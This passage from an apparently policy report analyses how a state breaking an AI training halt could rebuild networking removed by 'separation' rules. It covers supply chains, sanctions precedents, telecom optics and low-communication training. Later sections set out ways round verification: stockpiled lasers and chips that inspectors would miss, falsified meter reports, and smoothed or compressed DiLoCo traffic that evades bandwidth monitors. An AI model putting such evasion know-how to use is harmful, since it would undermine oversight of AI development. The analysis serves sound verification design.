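### What a halt would do to demand

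The 2026 shortage exists because companies are building AI data centres as fast as they can. A halt on training could end much of that construction, and a state would then be buying in a very different market from the one in the table of delivery times.

If the agreement stopped all new AI data centres, cloud companies would cancel the orders their contracts let them cancel and accept the rest without being able to install it. If factories took three months to cut production and half of their output was no longer needed, about 8 million surplus modules would pile up. That would be enough for 26 clusters of 100,000 accelerators at 400G, or 13 with the lower estimate of world output. Sellers would be looking for buyers, so delivery would take as long as shipping.

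The telecom bust of 2001 is the closest precedent for such a reversal. Through much of 2000, telephone and internet companies ordered equipment faster than makers could supply it, and Cisco committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of components in advance. When its customers ran out of money, Cisco's sales fell 30 percent in one quarter, from about $6.75 billion in the quarter ending in January 2001 to $4.73 billion in the next, and it wrote off $2.25 billion of excess inventory. Sales at JDS Uniphase, the optical component maker from which Lumentum later split off, fell from $925 million in the last quarter of 2000 to $329 million in the third quarter of 2001. For several years afterwards, brokers sold nearly new equipment from failed companies at a small fraction of its original price.

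The 2022 switch shortage also ended in a surplus, though more gently. Customers received what they had ordered, often more than they could install, and cut back on new orders. In November 2023 Cisco reported that product orders had fallen 20 percent in a year and estimated that customers had one to two quarters' worth of its products waiting to be installed. The change from a record backlog to a surplus took about a year and a half and happened without a treaty. Lumentum went through the same correction. In its November 2026 results, Hurlston said the company expected to add about $350 million of revenue in the next quarter, more than its entire quarterly revenue two years before.

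LightCounting has warned repeatedly that this could happen again. In an early 2026 report quoted by Lightwave, it cautioned suppliers that "demand tends to drop when shortages go away". In its 2025 report, it noted that a market correction often restores the balance between supply and demand, and hurts less if it comes soon. A halt would impose a correction on a date known in advance. That correction could arrive faster than the one in 2001, when customers took months to admit that they were in trouble.

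A surplus eventually ends as suppliers cut back. JDS Uniphase, for example, cut more than two thirds of its workforce within about two years of the telecom bust. After a halt of several years, fewer laser factories might be running, and a state might wait longer for new modules. But modules keep well in storage, and the types that piled up at the start of the halt would be the ones the idled accelerators need. Negotiators who wanted modules to stay scarce would have to count the leftover ones and buy, seal or destroy them.

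If the halt banned only the training of frontier models and let companies keep building for inference, much of the queue would remain. Dell'Oro, as reported by IEEE ComSoc, expects AI to account for more than half of the growth in front-end switch sales over the next few years, because AI agents need more ordinary processors alongside the accelerators. In some places they need nearly one processor per accelerator, where ten accelerators used to share one. Those processors and their storage also need networks. A state breaking this kind of halt would compete with its own cloud companies for switches and modules, although it could still put its own orders first.

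The separation rules could reduce that demand even if construction continued. If they applied to new data centres as well as existing ones, owners would have to install accelerators in small pods with slow outside connections. A pod limited to 1 or even 10 Mb/s would not need an 800G link to its neighbours. New inference centres would buy optics mainly for the inside of very large scale-up systems, for storage and for the processors, and the modules meant for AI clusters would lose most of their buyers. Companies in countries outside the agreement would keep ordering, but the fewer there were, the sooner the shortage would become a surplus.

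## Making switches and transceivers at home

If the other parties to a halt blocked exports to a state that broke it, that state would have to make its own switches and transceivers. No country makes every part of either. Quinn finds that Chinese companies lead in finished transceivers, Western companies supply the lasers and chips inside them, and China controls much of the raw material.

The textbook network for 100,000 accelerators needs about 600,000 transceivers at 400G and 3,900 switches. That is a small order for an existing factory, so the state would not have to match the world's output. The time needed to add capacity therefore matters mainly if the state has no working factory to redirect.

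### Indium and its wafers

Indium, the metal in indium phosphide lasers, is a by-product of zinc refining. Crangle (2026) estimates in *Indium*, a US Geological Survey summary, that the world refined about 1,100 tonnes in 2025. China refined 760 tonnes and South Korea 180. The United States refined none and imported all of the 220 tonnes it used. China restricted exports in February 2025, and that September it exported 72 percent less unworked indium than a year earlier.

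China has less leverage here than those figures suggest, because lasers use very little indium. If each 400G module has four lasers, 600,000 modules need 2.4 million lasers. Roughly 20,000 fit on a three-inch wafer. Even if only 5,000 per wafer worked, the order would take 480 wafers, which contain about five kilograms of indium worth about $2,000. Growing and slicing the crystals wastes much more indium than that, but even 100 kilograms would be only a twentieth of a percent of yearly American imports. By Crangle's figures, refineries in South Korea, Japan, Canada, Belgium and France could also produce about 245 tonnes more each year than they do now.

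Wafers come from fewer suppliers. Manufacturers combine very pure indium with phosphorus, grow the compound into a single crystal and slice it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, Sumitomo Electric of Japan and the American company AXT make almost 80 percent of the wafers, and JX Advanced Metals, also Japanese, makes about 10 percent. AXT makes most of its wafers in China and needs Chinese licences to export them. Large crystals with few defects are difficult to grow, so adding capacity can take years.

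China could therefore take over AXT's plants on its own territory, while the United States would depend largely on Japan. If Japan refused to sell, the United States would have to rely on its laser makers' stocks of wafers. Those might be enough for one cluster, since the 480 wafers it needs would fit in a few cupboards.

### Lasers

A laser maker grows very thin layers of related compounds on the wafer, etches them into lasers, cuts the wafer up and tests the pieces. Lumentum's chief executive says new capacity takes three to five years. The company's next American plant, in Greensboro, North Carolina, should take less time because Lumentum bought it in working order from the chipmaker Qorvo and is keeping its experienced staff. Even so, Evertiq's *Lumentum expands with new US manufacturing facility* (2026) reports that Lumentum expects production to ramp up in mid-2028, more than two years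 after it announced the purchase.

Companies can expand a running laser plant much faster than they can build a new one. Lumentum's twelvefold expansion of its main plant near Tokyo over two years amounts to doubling output about every seven months, though not every plant should be expected to match that. The company plans to spend at least $350 million more on that plant and nearby facilities, according to 聯合新聞網. James argued in Tom's Hardware in July 2026 that larger wafers would relieve the laser shortage sooner than new factories, which he said take three years. A six-inch wafer has four times the area of a three-inch one, and Coherent was already getting a higher share of working lasers from the six-inch wafers.

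The United States has laser plants. NVIDIA's *Coherent Breaks Ground on Expanded Texas Facility, Scaling AI’s Optical Backbone* describes the expansion of one of them and notes that American supply chains for the materials involved have been thin for years. They may be too thin to supply the whole industry, but a government that took priority at one plant would need only a few hundred wafers.

China's laser makers trail at the highest speeds. Lumentum is the only company shipping large volumes of 200 Gb/s-per-lane lasers with built-in modulators, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center optical interconnect market to hit $144 billion by 2030*. Many 1.6T modules use these lasers. The common 400G and 800G modules need only 100 Gb/s per lane, so a state could avoid the lasers that are hardest to make by rebuilding at those speeds.

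Silicon photonics also helps China because a 400G module of this kind needs one or two simpler lasers instead of four that are harder to make. Yuanjie, a Chinese laser company, began selling these simpler lasers for data centres in volume in 2025. In a forecast Yuanjie commissioned for its application to list shares in Hong Kong, silicon photonics grows to 63.7 percent of data-centre optical revenue by 2030. Yuanjie benefits from a high forecast, but the laser shortage is already pushing module makers towards silicon photonics.

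### Signal processors and switch chips

The signal processor in a transceiver and the switch chip in a switch are advanced digital chips. American companies, chiefly Broadcom and Marvell, design most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them. A new design typically takes two or three years. A factory then needs roughly four to six months to turn blank silicon into packaged and tested chips.

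American companies already have the designs, so the United States would only need a little factory time. About 60 chips of the largest printable size fit on a standard wafer, so 3,900 switch chips would take 65 wafers, or about 200 if two thirds of the chips were faulty. Signal processors are far smaller, and 600,000 of them might take another 600 wafers. If Taiwan refused to make the chips, production could move to TSMC's factory in Arizona, which uses the same family of processes as the chips in today's 51.2 Tb/s switches. Moving a design there would take some months, and the government would also have to find somewhere to package the chips, because most packaging is done in Asia.

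China's clearest gap is in signal processors. Nikkei Asia's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech* describes a nearly complete Chinese supply chain for transceivers, from materials to modules, that still relies on American developers for the main processor chip. Chinese engineers can avoid needing these processors by using linear pluggable modules, which leave the chips at either end of the link to clean up the signal. But those chips then need strong signal circuits of their own, and engineers may have to tune each combination of switch, module and network card. This is much easier for a company that designs all three than for one fitting modules to Nvidia's equipment.

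China is closer to making its own switch chips. Huawei designs them for its own products, and by 2024 Centec, a chip designer in Suzhou, was delivering small batches of chips of up to 25.6 Tb/s. Broadcom made its first 25.6 Tb/s chip on a 7-nanometre process, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, also has a 7-nanometre process. A 25.6 Tb/s chip serves only 64 ports at 400G, so the 400G network would grow to four tiers and about 10,900 switches, the same as the 800G network with 51.2 Tb/s chips.

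That is nearly three times as many switches, but SMIC could supply the chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), estimated that SMIC would have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. If SMIC got 20 working switch chips from each wafer, the network would take about 550 wafers, or 1 percent of one month's capacity. The Chinese government would lose very few accelerators by using those wafers for switches. A 51.2 Tb/s chip would be harder to make, because Western designs use a 5-nanometre process and SMIC has much less experience with anything finer than 7 nanometres.

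### Assembling modules and switches

To assemble a transceiver, workers and machines mount the laser, photodetector and chips on a small circuit board and align the lenses with the fibre. For the most sensitive joints, a machine turns on the laser, moves the lens until the most light gets through, and glues it in place. Technicians then load the firmware and test each module at high and low temperatures. Much of the equipment is specialised, but none of these steps requires a chip factory.

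New module factories are quicker to build than laser factories, though not always by much. Optical companies' current expansion projects mostly take one to three years, according to a September 2026 summary in Yicai's *美国光通信龙头Lumentum产能告急 2029年初产能已售罄* (2026). That range covers projects across the supply chain, so a plain assembly line in an existing building is probably near the short end. The special circuit boards inside modules are another constraint, and Nikkei Asia reports they have been scarce for several quarters.

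Commercial caution causes part of the delay. A manager at one transceiver supplier told Nikkei Asia that a single client's orders up to 2028 would fill about 20 new production lines, while the company had three. The manager was still hesitating to expand because the decision could affect the company for a decade. A government that wanted one cluster would not care whether the line made a profit.

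China has more than enough assembly lines. The United States has few, but the revenue of one small company, Applied Optoelectronics of Texas, gives an idea of what they could make. At $500 per module, its quarterly revenue equals up to 160,000 modules. At that rate, the 229,000 modules for a network with copper in the racks and a thin top tier would take a little over four months, and the full 600,000 would take about eleven. The company's American output is lower because it also has factories in Taiwan and China, but Coherent and the contract manufacturers could add lines. Making the modules within a year looks realistic for the thin network but optimistic for the full one.

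Assembling the switches is the easiest stage, because factories that build servers can build switches too. Huawei, H3C and Ruijie make them in China, although H3C and Ruijie use Broadcom's chips in many models. The United States has fewer such factories, but it needs only a few thousand switches, and using existing designs would save most of the engineering time. If they had the chips, either country could probably build enough switches within several months.

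### ZTE and Huawei under American sanctions

Two Chinese companies have had to work without American parts at short notice. The first was ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, which had broken American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. On 15 April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying it with components and technology. Caixin Global's *ZTE Halts Main Business Operations Following U.S. Ban* (2018) quotes the company's filing of 9 May, 24 days later, announcing that its "major operating activities" had ceased. ZTE still had enough cash, but it could not legally buy the American parts its products used.

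ZTE did not find substitutes. The ban ended on 13 July, after the company paid a $1 billion penalty and placed $400 million in escrow, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). Both sums were in addition to $892 million in earlier penalties.

A state planning to break a halt would be better placed than ZTE, because it would choose the date and could order parts beforehand. The ban also covered more than hardware, so missing parts may not have been the only reason work stopped. Even so, a large manufacturer that lost access to a few essential American chips could not replace them within three months, and neither could its suppliers in China.

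Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, had more time. The United States restricted Huawei's purchases of American technology in May 2019 and a year later barred chip factories that used American technology from making advanced chips for it. In a speech in February 2023, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards over three years.

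Nellis and Hu, reporting for Reuters, could not verify the numbers. Ren did not specify which parts Huawei had replaced or what share of its supply they made up (Taipei Times, 2023). The effort was expensive, since TRT World's *Huawei replaced over 13,000 parts hit by US curbs* puts the company's 2022 research spending at $23.8 billion.

Most of those 13,000 parts were probably ordinary ones such as connectors, power regulators and small chips, for which China had other makers. Advanced chips took longer. PhoneArena's *Since getting banned from its U.S. supply chain, Huawei replaced 13,000 parts* reported in 2023 that Huawei was about to launch a phone with a three-year-old processor. A state replacing one model of switch and one or two models of transceiver would have far fewer boards to redesign than Huawei, and could finish in well under three years. But redesigning the board would not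 help if the state lacked a suitable switch chip.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, on the market since 2025, is the best evidence of what China can now build. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, by Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Huawei, describes a system of 48 servers, each with eight accelerators and seven switch chips. Fibre connects the servers to another 112 switch chips in four separate racks.

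The 336 switch chips in the servers have 16 links each to the separate racks, or 5,376 in total. The 112 switch chips in those racks have 48 ports each, also 5,376 in total, so every accelerator can send at full speed across the whole system. Huawei needed 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators. Chips with more ports would have reduced that number, but Huawei evidently preferred to use many modest ones.

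Patel and colleagues count 6,912 linear pluggable transceivers at 400G in each CloudMatrix system, or 18 per accelerator, compared with six in a textbook three-tier network. For 100,000 accelerators, Huawei's design would take 260 systems and 1.8 million modules. Nvidia uses copper inside its racks partly to avoid this expense. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia abandoned an optical system of 256 accelerators because the system was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable. They consider Huawei's choice sensible for a country with ample electricity and strong network manufacturing. A CloudMatrix system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack and delivers almost twice the computation.

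The system makes it much less likely that a ban on American signal processors would stop China from building clusters, because most of its links are optical and the modules don't use those chips. It is weaker evidence that China can make all the parts itself. Patel and colleagues found that TSMC had made the great majority of the accelerators' chips. Huawei obtained some of them by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The memory came largely from Samsung, and Huawei's switch chips may also have come from foreign factories.

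CloudMatrix would be hard for inspectors to separate, because they could remove the modules and the four switch racks but not the 336 switch chips on the server boards. Without the modules, each group of eight accelerators would still work together, leaving modest capacity for inference but far too little to train a leading model. China would also have to replace 6,912 modules for each system, though its own companies could supply them.

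### What either state could make within a year

China and the United States each lack a few parts, but not the same ones. The assessments below are for a network of 100,000 accelerators and assume that the country has no stockpile of the part and can't import it. The times for chips and finished switches are estimates.

| Part | Time to add capacity | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indium phosphide wafers | Years | Yes, in existing plants | Only from stock |
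| Lasers for 400G and 800G | 2 to 5 years | Probably, with silicon photonics | Yes, in existing plants |
| Signal processors | 4 to 6 months for an existing design, years for a new one | Unlikely, but linear modules avoid them | Probably, in Arizona |
| Transceiver assembly | 1 to 3 years | Yes | Enough for a thin network |
| Switch chips up to 25.6 Tb/s | As for signal processors | Probably | Probably, in Arizona |
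| Switch chips of 51.2 Tb/s and above | As for signal processors | Unlikely | Probably, in Arizona |
| Finished switches | Several months | Yes | Yes |

China could probably make a complete 400G network within a year, though it would need more switches and power than an American design. It would have the most trouble with clusters of Nvidia accelerators, because linear modules and Huawei's switches don't work as well with Nvidia's equipment as with Huawei's, and Chinese companies can't make NVLink switches. For the United States, the slowest step would be assembly, or getting the chips if Taiwan refused to help. A state with none of these industries would need several years and would do better to smuggle the equipment.

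Stockpiled components shorten all of this, because the hardest parts to make are small and easy to store. A state would need 3,900 switch chips of 51.2 Tb/s, 600,000 signal processors and at most 2.4 million lasers. The switch chips would fit in a van, and the signal processors would cost less than the $300 million needed for finished modules. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled far more components than this before American export controls took effect, buying 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million accelerators.

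If China had stockpiled the chips and lasers, it could use its ordinary assembly lines to build a network in weeks or a few months instead of a year. The United States would gain less from stockpiling components, since it would still have to assemble the modules, and its government would do better to store finished ones. A halt might require owners to declare switches and transceivers, but stockpiled components would be harder to detect, because signal processors and lasers have many other uses and module makers hold large numbers of them as normal working stock. Inspectors who counted only finished modules would miss parts that a Chinese factory could turn into enough modules for a cluster within weeks.

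## Training on older, slower or telecom-grade equipment

A state that could not quickly buy or make parts as good as the withheld ones might still train on worse ones. Cloud companies installed millions of 100G parts before they moved to 400G, and telephone companies use optics that carry data between cities. The slowdown from using such equipment would depend on how much data the accelerators exchange in each training step.

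### Gradients over a slower network

A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1, has 1.34 TB of gradients at two bytes per parameter. If each pod of 128 accelerators holds one copy of the model, the pods can combine their gradients with a common form of all-reduce, in which they form a ring, pass partial sums around it and then pass the totals around. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper on training across several data centres, the traffic is proportional to 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of participants. With dozens of pods this factor is almost 2, so each pod sends about 2.7 TB per step.

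The 128 accelerators share that load, about 21 GB each. A 400 Gb/s port sends 50 GB per second, so the exchange takes about 0.4 seconds. The table assumes that computing takes ten seconds per step, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a reasonable order of magnitude, and that the accelerators wait while the gradients travel. Its last column assumes 235,000 steps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated that number for DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

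| Speed per accelerator | Gradient exchange | Whole step | Slowdown | 235,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.4 s | 10.4 s | 4% | 28 days |
| 100 Gb/s | 1.7 s | 11.7 s | 17% | 32 days |
| 50 Gb/s | 3.4 s | 13.4 s | 34% | 36 days |
| 10 Gb/s | 17 s | 27 s | 170% | 73 days |

With no exchange, the run would take 27 days. A cluster at 100 Gb/s per accelerator would finish less than a week later, and one at 50 Gb/s about nine days later. An unsealed front-end network might offer roughly 50 Gb/s. The percentage slowdowns would double if each step took five seconds of computing instead of ten.

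Developers can run part of the gradient exchange during the computation. The backward pass takes about two thirds of the computing in a step and produces the gradients layer by layer, so the network can send the finished ones while the accelerators work on the rest. At 100 Gb/s, this overlap could keep most of the 1.7-second exchange from lengthening the step. At 10 Gb/s it would help much less, because the exchange alone takes longer than the computing.

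### Traffic the example leaves out

The example counts only the gradients that pass between pods. Ignoring traffic inside a pod is valid only if the pod fits within one scale-up network. A pod of 128 accelerators in ordinary eight-GPU servers spans 16 servers, and traffic between those servers also has to cross the replacement network.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek's, add the most network traffic. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers send each token to eight experts. Each token is sent as 7,168 numbers, about 14 KB, and DeepSeek limits each token's eight experts to at most four servers. The data travel to the experts and back in both the forward and backward passes, for a total of up to 13 MB per token. If a cluster of 8,192 accelerators divides DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens among 64 pods, each pod handles about a million tokens per step and moves up to 13 TB, five times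 as much as for the gradients.

At 400 Gb/s per accelerator, that traffic would take about 2 seconds, at 100 Gb/s about 8 and at 10 Gb/s about 83. These are upper estimates, because some experts will be on the same server as the token and developers also overlap this traffic with computing. But at 100 Gb/s, gradients and experts together could add ten seconds to a ten-second step, which would double the length of the run.

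A larger scale-up network avoids most of this. If each 72-GPU Nvidia rack held its own copy of the model, the expert traffic would stay on NVLink. But the gradients would leave through 72 ports instead of 128, so the exchange at 100 Gb/s would take 3 seconds instead of 1.7. A state with rack-scale machines might therefore lose about 30 percent on a 100 Gb/s network, while one with eight-GPU servers might lose 100 percent. The newer rack-scale machines depend less on the replacement network, provided the halt has left their NVLink switches in place.

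How a model is split across servers also matters. With pipeline parallelism, a step of a million tokens sends about 29 GB between neighbouring servers, which eight accelerators could transfer in 0.3 seconds at 100 Gb/s each, or 3 seconds at 10 Gb/s each. Tensor parallelism needs several exchanges in every layer, so engineers normally keep it inside the scale-up network. A state that had to run it over old Ethernet would need far more bandwidth than it needs to exchange gradients.

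Latency reduces the time left for sending data, so the data has to move faster. Inside a building, latency hardly matters for gradients. Light in a fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, which rules out some kinds of traffic over long distances but not others. DeepSeek-V3's expert exchanges happen one after another, four in each of 58 layers. If the servers were 1,000 kilometres apart, those 232 trips would add about 1.2 seconds every time a group of tokens passed through the model, and a single step usually contains several such groups.

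Gradients need only one exchange per training step, so they can travel much further. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a ring of 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The signal spends 24 milliseconds in transit, out of 250 allowed for the whole exchange, so latency raises the bandwidth requirement by only about a tenth. In Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, latency becomes an absolute barrier only for runs of about 2 × 10³¹ operations, tens of thousands of times the computation Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

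### 100G modules and used switches

A 100G module is simpler than a 400G one. The common types have four lanes of 25 Gb/s and use two levels of brightness instead of four, and most don't need the digital signal processor that China has trouble making. Some short-reach versions use gallium arsenide lasers, which avoids the indium phosphide shortage, but they need a different type of fibre and reach only about 100 metres.

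Using slower modules does not reduce the number needed. A three-tier optical network for 100,000 accelerators has 600,000 transceiver ends at any speed. Older 100G modules fit QSFP-DD sockets, but they need adapters to fit Nvidia's OSFP sockets.

The gain is larger for switches. An old 12.8 Tb/s chip has 128 ports at 100G, so a state could connect 100,000 accelerators with about 3,900 such switches instead of the 22,000 it would need at 400G.

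Slower links also reduce the number of modern switches needed to begin training. At 100G per accelerator, about 590 switches of 51.2 Tb/s could connect 100,000 accelerators in two tiers. This network would be one plane of the four-plane design that needs 2,300 switches. A state whose network cards can spread traffic over several planes could begin training on the first plane and add the others as switches arrived.

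Used equipment is less convenient because retired 100G switches often have only 32 ports. Three tiers of these switches can connect at most 8,192 accelerators, which would take 1,280 switches and about 49,000 transceiver ends. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need four tiers and about 21,900 switches. Brokers could plausibly supply the smaller network over several months, but a government would have to take switches out of working data centres to build the larger one.

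Old parts also fail more often, so a state would need more spares and would lose some training time to repairs.

### Telecom optics

Telephone and cloud companies use coherent transceivers for long distances. Ordinary modules vary only the brightness of their light, while a coherent module also varies the light's phase (the timing of its waves) and sends separate data in two polarisations, so each pulse can carry eight bits instead of two. The receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser to recover the signal, and a powerful signal processor corrects the distortion from the fibre. Plug-in 400G versions reach tens to hundreds of kilometres, and larger systems with amplifiers along the route reach thousands.

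Makers rarely publish prices for coherent telecom modules, but a reasonable estimate for a plug-in 400G module is a few thousand dollars, compared with an average of about $500 for the modules in data centres. At $3,000 each, 600,000 would cost $1.8 billion instead of $300 million. A government could probably afford that, but it might struggle to buy enough modules. The telecom market is a small fraction of the size of the data-centre market, so an order that large could take up much of a year's output. Coherent modules also use more power than short-reach ones, and many server network cards were not designed to power or cool them.

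Coherent modules are worth the expense when fibre is the costly part of the link. Epoch AI estimates that burying a long-distance cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre. Coherent modules can use slightly different colours of light, so 64 channels of 800G can share one pair of fibres. A typical link inside a data hall is perhaps 50 metres long and its fibre costs very little, so packing more data into it saves a buyer almost nothing.

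Links between buildings also need few modules. The pods in each building add up their gradients first, so the buildings only have to exchange the totals. For the 671-billion-parameter model, each of two buildings sends 1.34 TB per step. Doing that in one second takes 27 channels of 400G, with a module at each end. The 54 modules cost about $160,000 at $3,000 each, and all the channels fit on one pair of fibres. The pods in each building still need their own network to produce the totals, so telecom optics can join working clusters into a larger one but do little for a cluster with no switches.

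Companies already train across sites this way. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's 23-site network is a hypothetical design for a 10-gigawatt cluster that would train a far larger model, with 6 million Gb/s between neighbouring sites. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. A state in a hurry would have to use fibre already in the ground because it would have no time to dig cable trenches.

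### Training with infrequent exchange

Developers can also use training methods that place less demand on the network. The best-known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each group of accelerators, called a learner, has a full copy of the model and trains it on its own text for many steps without exchanging data with the others. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The learners average these changes, apply the result to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and continue training from there.

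The learners' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the method is not mathematically the same as ordinary training. Later versions send one part of the model at a time while the learners keep computing, which avoids traffic spikes. They also round the numbers they send. In the Google paper, four bits per number worked almost as well as sixteen, but two bits raised the model's error by 32 percent.

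Google simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres with one-second steps. Conventional training needed 198 Gb/s to keep the accelerators computing 95 percent of the time, while *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's 2026 version of DiLoCo, needed 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with four-bit numbers. If the requirement grows in proportion to model size and shrinks proportionally as steps get longer, a 671-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps and four-bit numbers would need roughly 10 Gb/s at each site, which a single 100G module could carry.

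*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over real network links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have been. The full paper describes the comparison as "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved bandwidth for the conventional method. The more useful result is that the learners ran about as fast spread across the country as they did in one data centre.

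This approach would also suit a network built from unreliable parts, because a failure stops one learner while the rest carry on. In Google's simulations, each chip fails once a year on average. With 150,000 chips, a conventional run that can continue without its failed machines does useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for eight independent learners. With 1.2 million chips, the figures fall to 58 and 88 percent.

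### How far low-communication training has got

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for governance, distinguishes large cloud companies that spread a training run over their own sites from volunteers who pool computers over the internet. The volunteer projects publish the most about what slow links can do. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that up to 20 participants trained together, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. In tests that limited each participant's internet connection to 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up, participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so their accelerators were busy 94.5 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, was 82.1 percent.

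Lidin and colleagues also tested the finished models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Where trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | Internet | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1 |
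| K2 (LLM360) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | One cluster | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B matched the two models from ordinary clusters on this test and did slightly worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The models were trained on different text, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the slow links hurt performance. The developers also have an interest in a good result, since their company runs the network that trained the model. Still, Covenant-72B is a large improvement on Consilience, which scored lower than the far smaller LLaMA-2-7B.

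All of these runs were small by the standards of leading laboratories. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a framework for models above 100 billion parameters, but no published research reports a frontier-scale run on slow links.

Epoch AI thinks such a run is technically feasible, and its main doubt is whether volunteers could gather enough accelerators this decade. That obstacle would not apply to a state that has broken a halt, because separation leaves its accelerators in place. The state would, however, lose efficiency. Epoch AI infers from earlier Google research that a developer using eight learners instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation to train the same model. It extrapolates to 6 times as much for 10,000 learners, or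 another factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase.

If each 128-accelerator pod acted as a learner, a cluster of 8,192 accelerators would have 64 learners and need about 2.3 times the computation. A cluster of 100,000 would have 781 learners and need about 3.7 times the computation, so it would do the work of about 27,000 accelerators on a proper network. Even a 100 Gb/s network would be far better, since it adds only 17 percent for gradients. Both approaches have to handle the expert traffic inside each pod. A state would probably use infrequent exchange to join a few large groups of accelerators, or to use its cluster while it waited for switches.

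The size of the loss is uncertain. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found no clear loss with eight learners on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and a slight one with 16 learners on a smaller model. The method also did better with more training text, which suggests large runs might lose less than Epoch AI's extrapolation implies. However, Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their variant of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training, as the Google paper acknowledges. Nobody has published a test with hundreds of learners and a model of several hundred billion parameters.

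Reinforcement learning, in which a trained model improves by attempting problems and learning from its scored answers, can work with an even weaker network. Most of the work is generating answers, and the machines doing it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model while the next update is in transit. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 that learned from the output of more than 800 machines connected over the internet. A state that already had a strong model when the halt began could improve it this way with a much weaker network than it would need to train a new one.

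### Telling low-communication training from inference

A state that trained on whatever basic network the inspectors had left in its data centre would not have to buy anything. The pod-limit proposal relies on meters to detect this, and low-communication training is the obvious threat to that method. In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small test of whether the two kinds of traffic can still be told apart.

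The tests used two servers with two Nvidia A100 accelerators each, joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, and training a mixture-of-experts model produced similar traffic. Serving a trained text model needed about 10 KB per second. Among the trained models, image generators came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second, with bursts of about 700 KB per second. Generating short videos needed less bandwidth because each video takes so long to compute.

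Sarbakysh and Moskvin then trained the Llama model with a basic form of DiLoCo. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second, thousands of times the normal inference traffic, and the monitor flagged it. They also concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB per second would keep the training runs they tried from finishing in a reasonable time.

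The paper acknowledges that its test is weak evidence about a real data centre. The test used four accelerators, far fewer than a pod of 128, and the models were small enough to fit on one or two accelerators. The monitoring software ran on the owner's servers, so a government could falsify the software's reports. The test covered only the basic form of DiLoCo, whereas Google's newer versions spread the traffic more evenly and Covenant-72B's participants compressed it much further. It did not cover reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small part of a model, and the paper warns that bandwidth limits may not work against either.

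## How much delay separation adds

A state that breaks a halt can wait for good parts, make its own, or start with poor ones. Whichever it chooses, restarting would have taken some time even without separation, so only the additional weeks count as delay caused by separation.

### A formula for the added delay

Starting a large training run takes time, even on a cluster with an intact network. The owner has to restore full power and cooling, replace failed accelerators, and load the training software and data. R is the number of weeks this takes.

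If the switches and transceivers are in a store, the owner can do all of this while waiting for parts. The parts arrive after the retrieval time or the replacement time, whichever is shorter, and technicians then need another I weeks to install them. The cluster is ready when both jobs are done, so the delay that separation adds is:

added delay = max(0, min(retrieval time, replacement time) + I − R)

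The "max" sets the delay to zero if the parts would be in place before the other work was finished. Full-scale tests of the finished network do not count toward the delay, because the owner would run them in either case.

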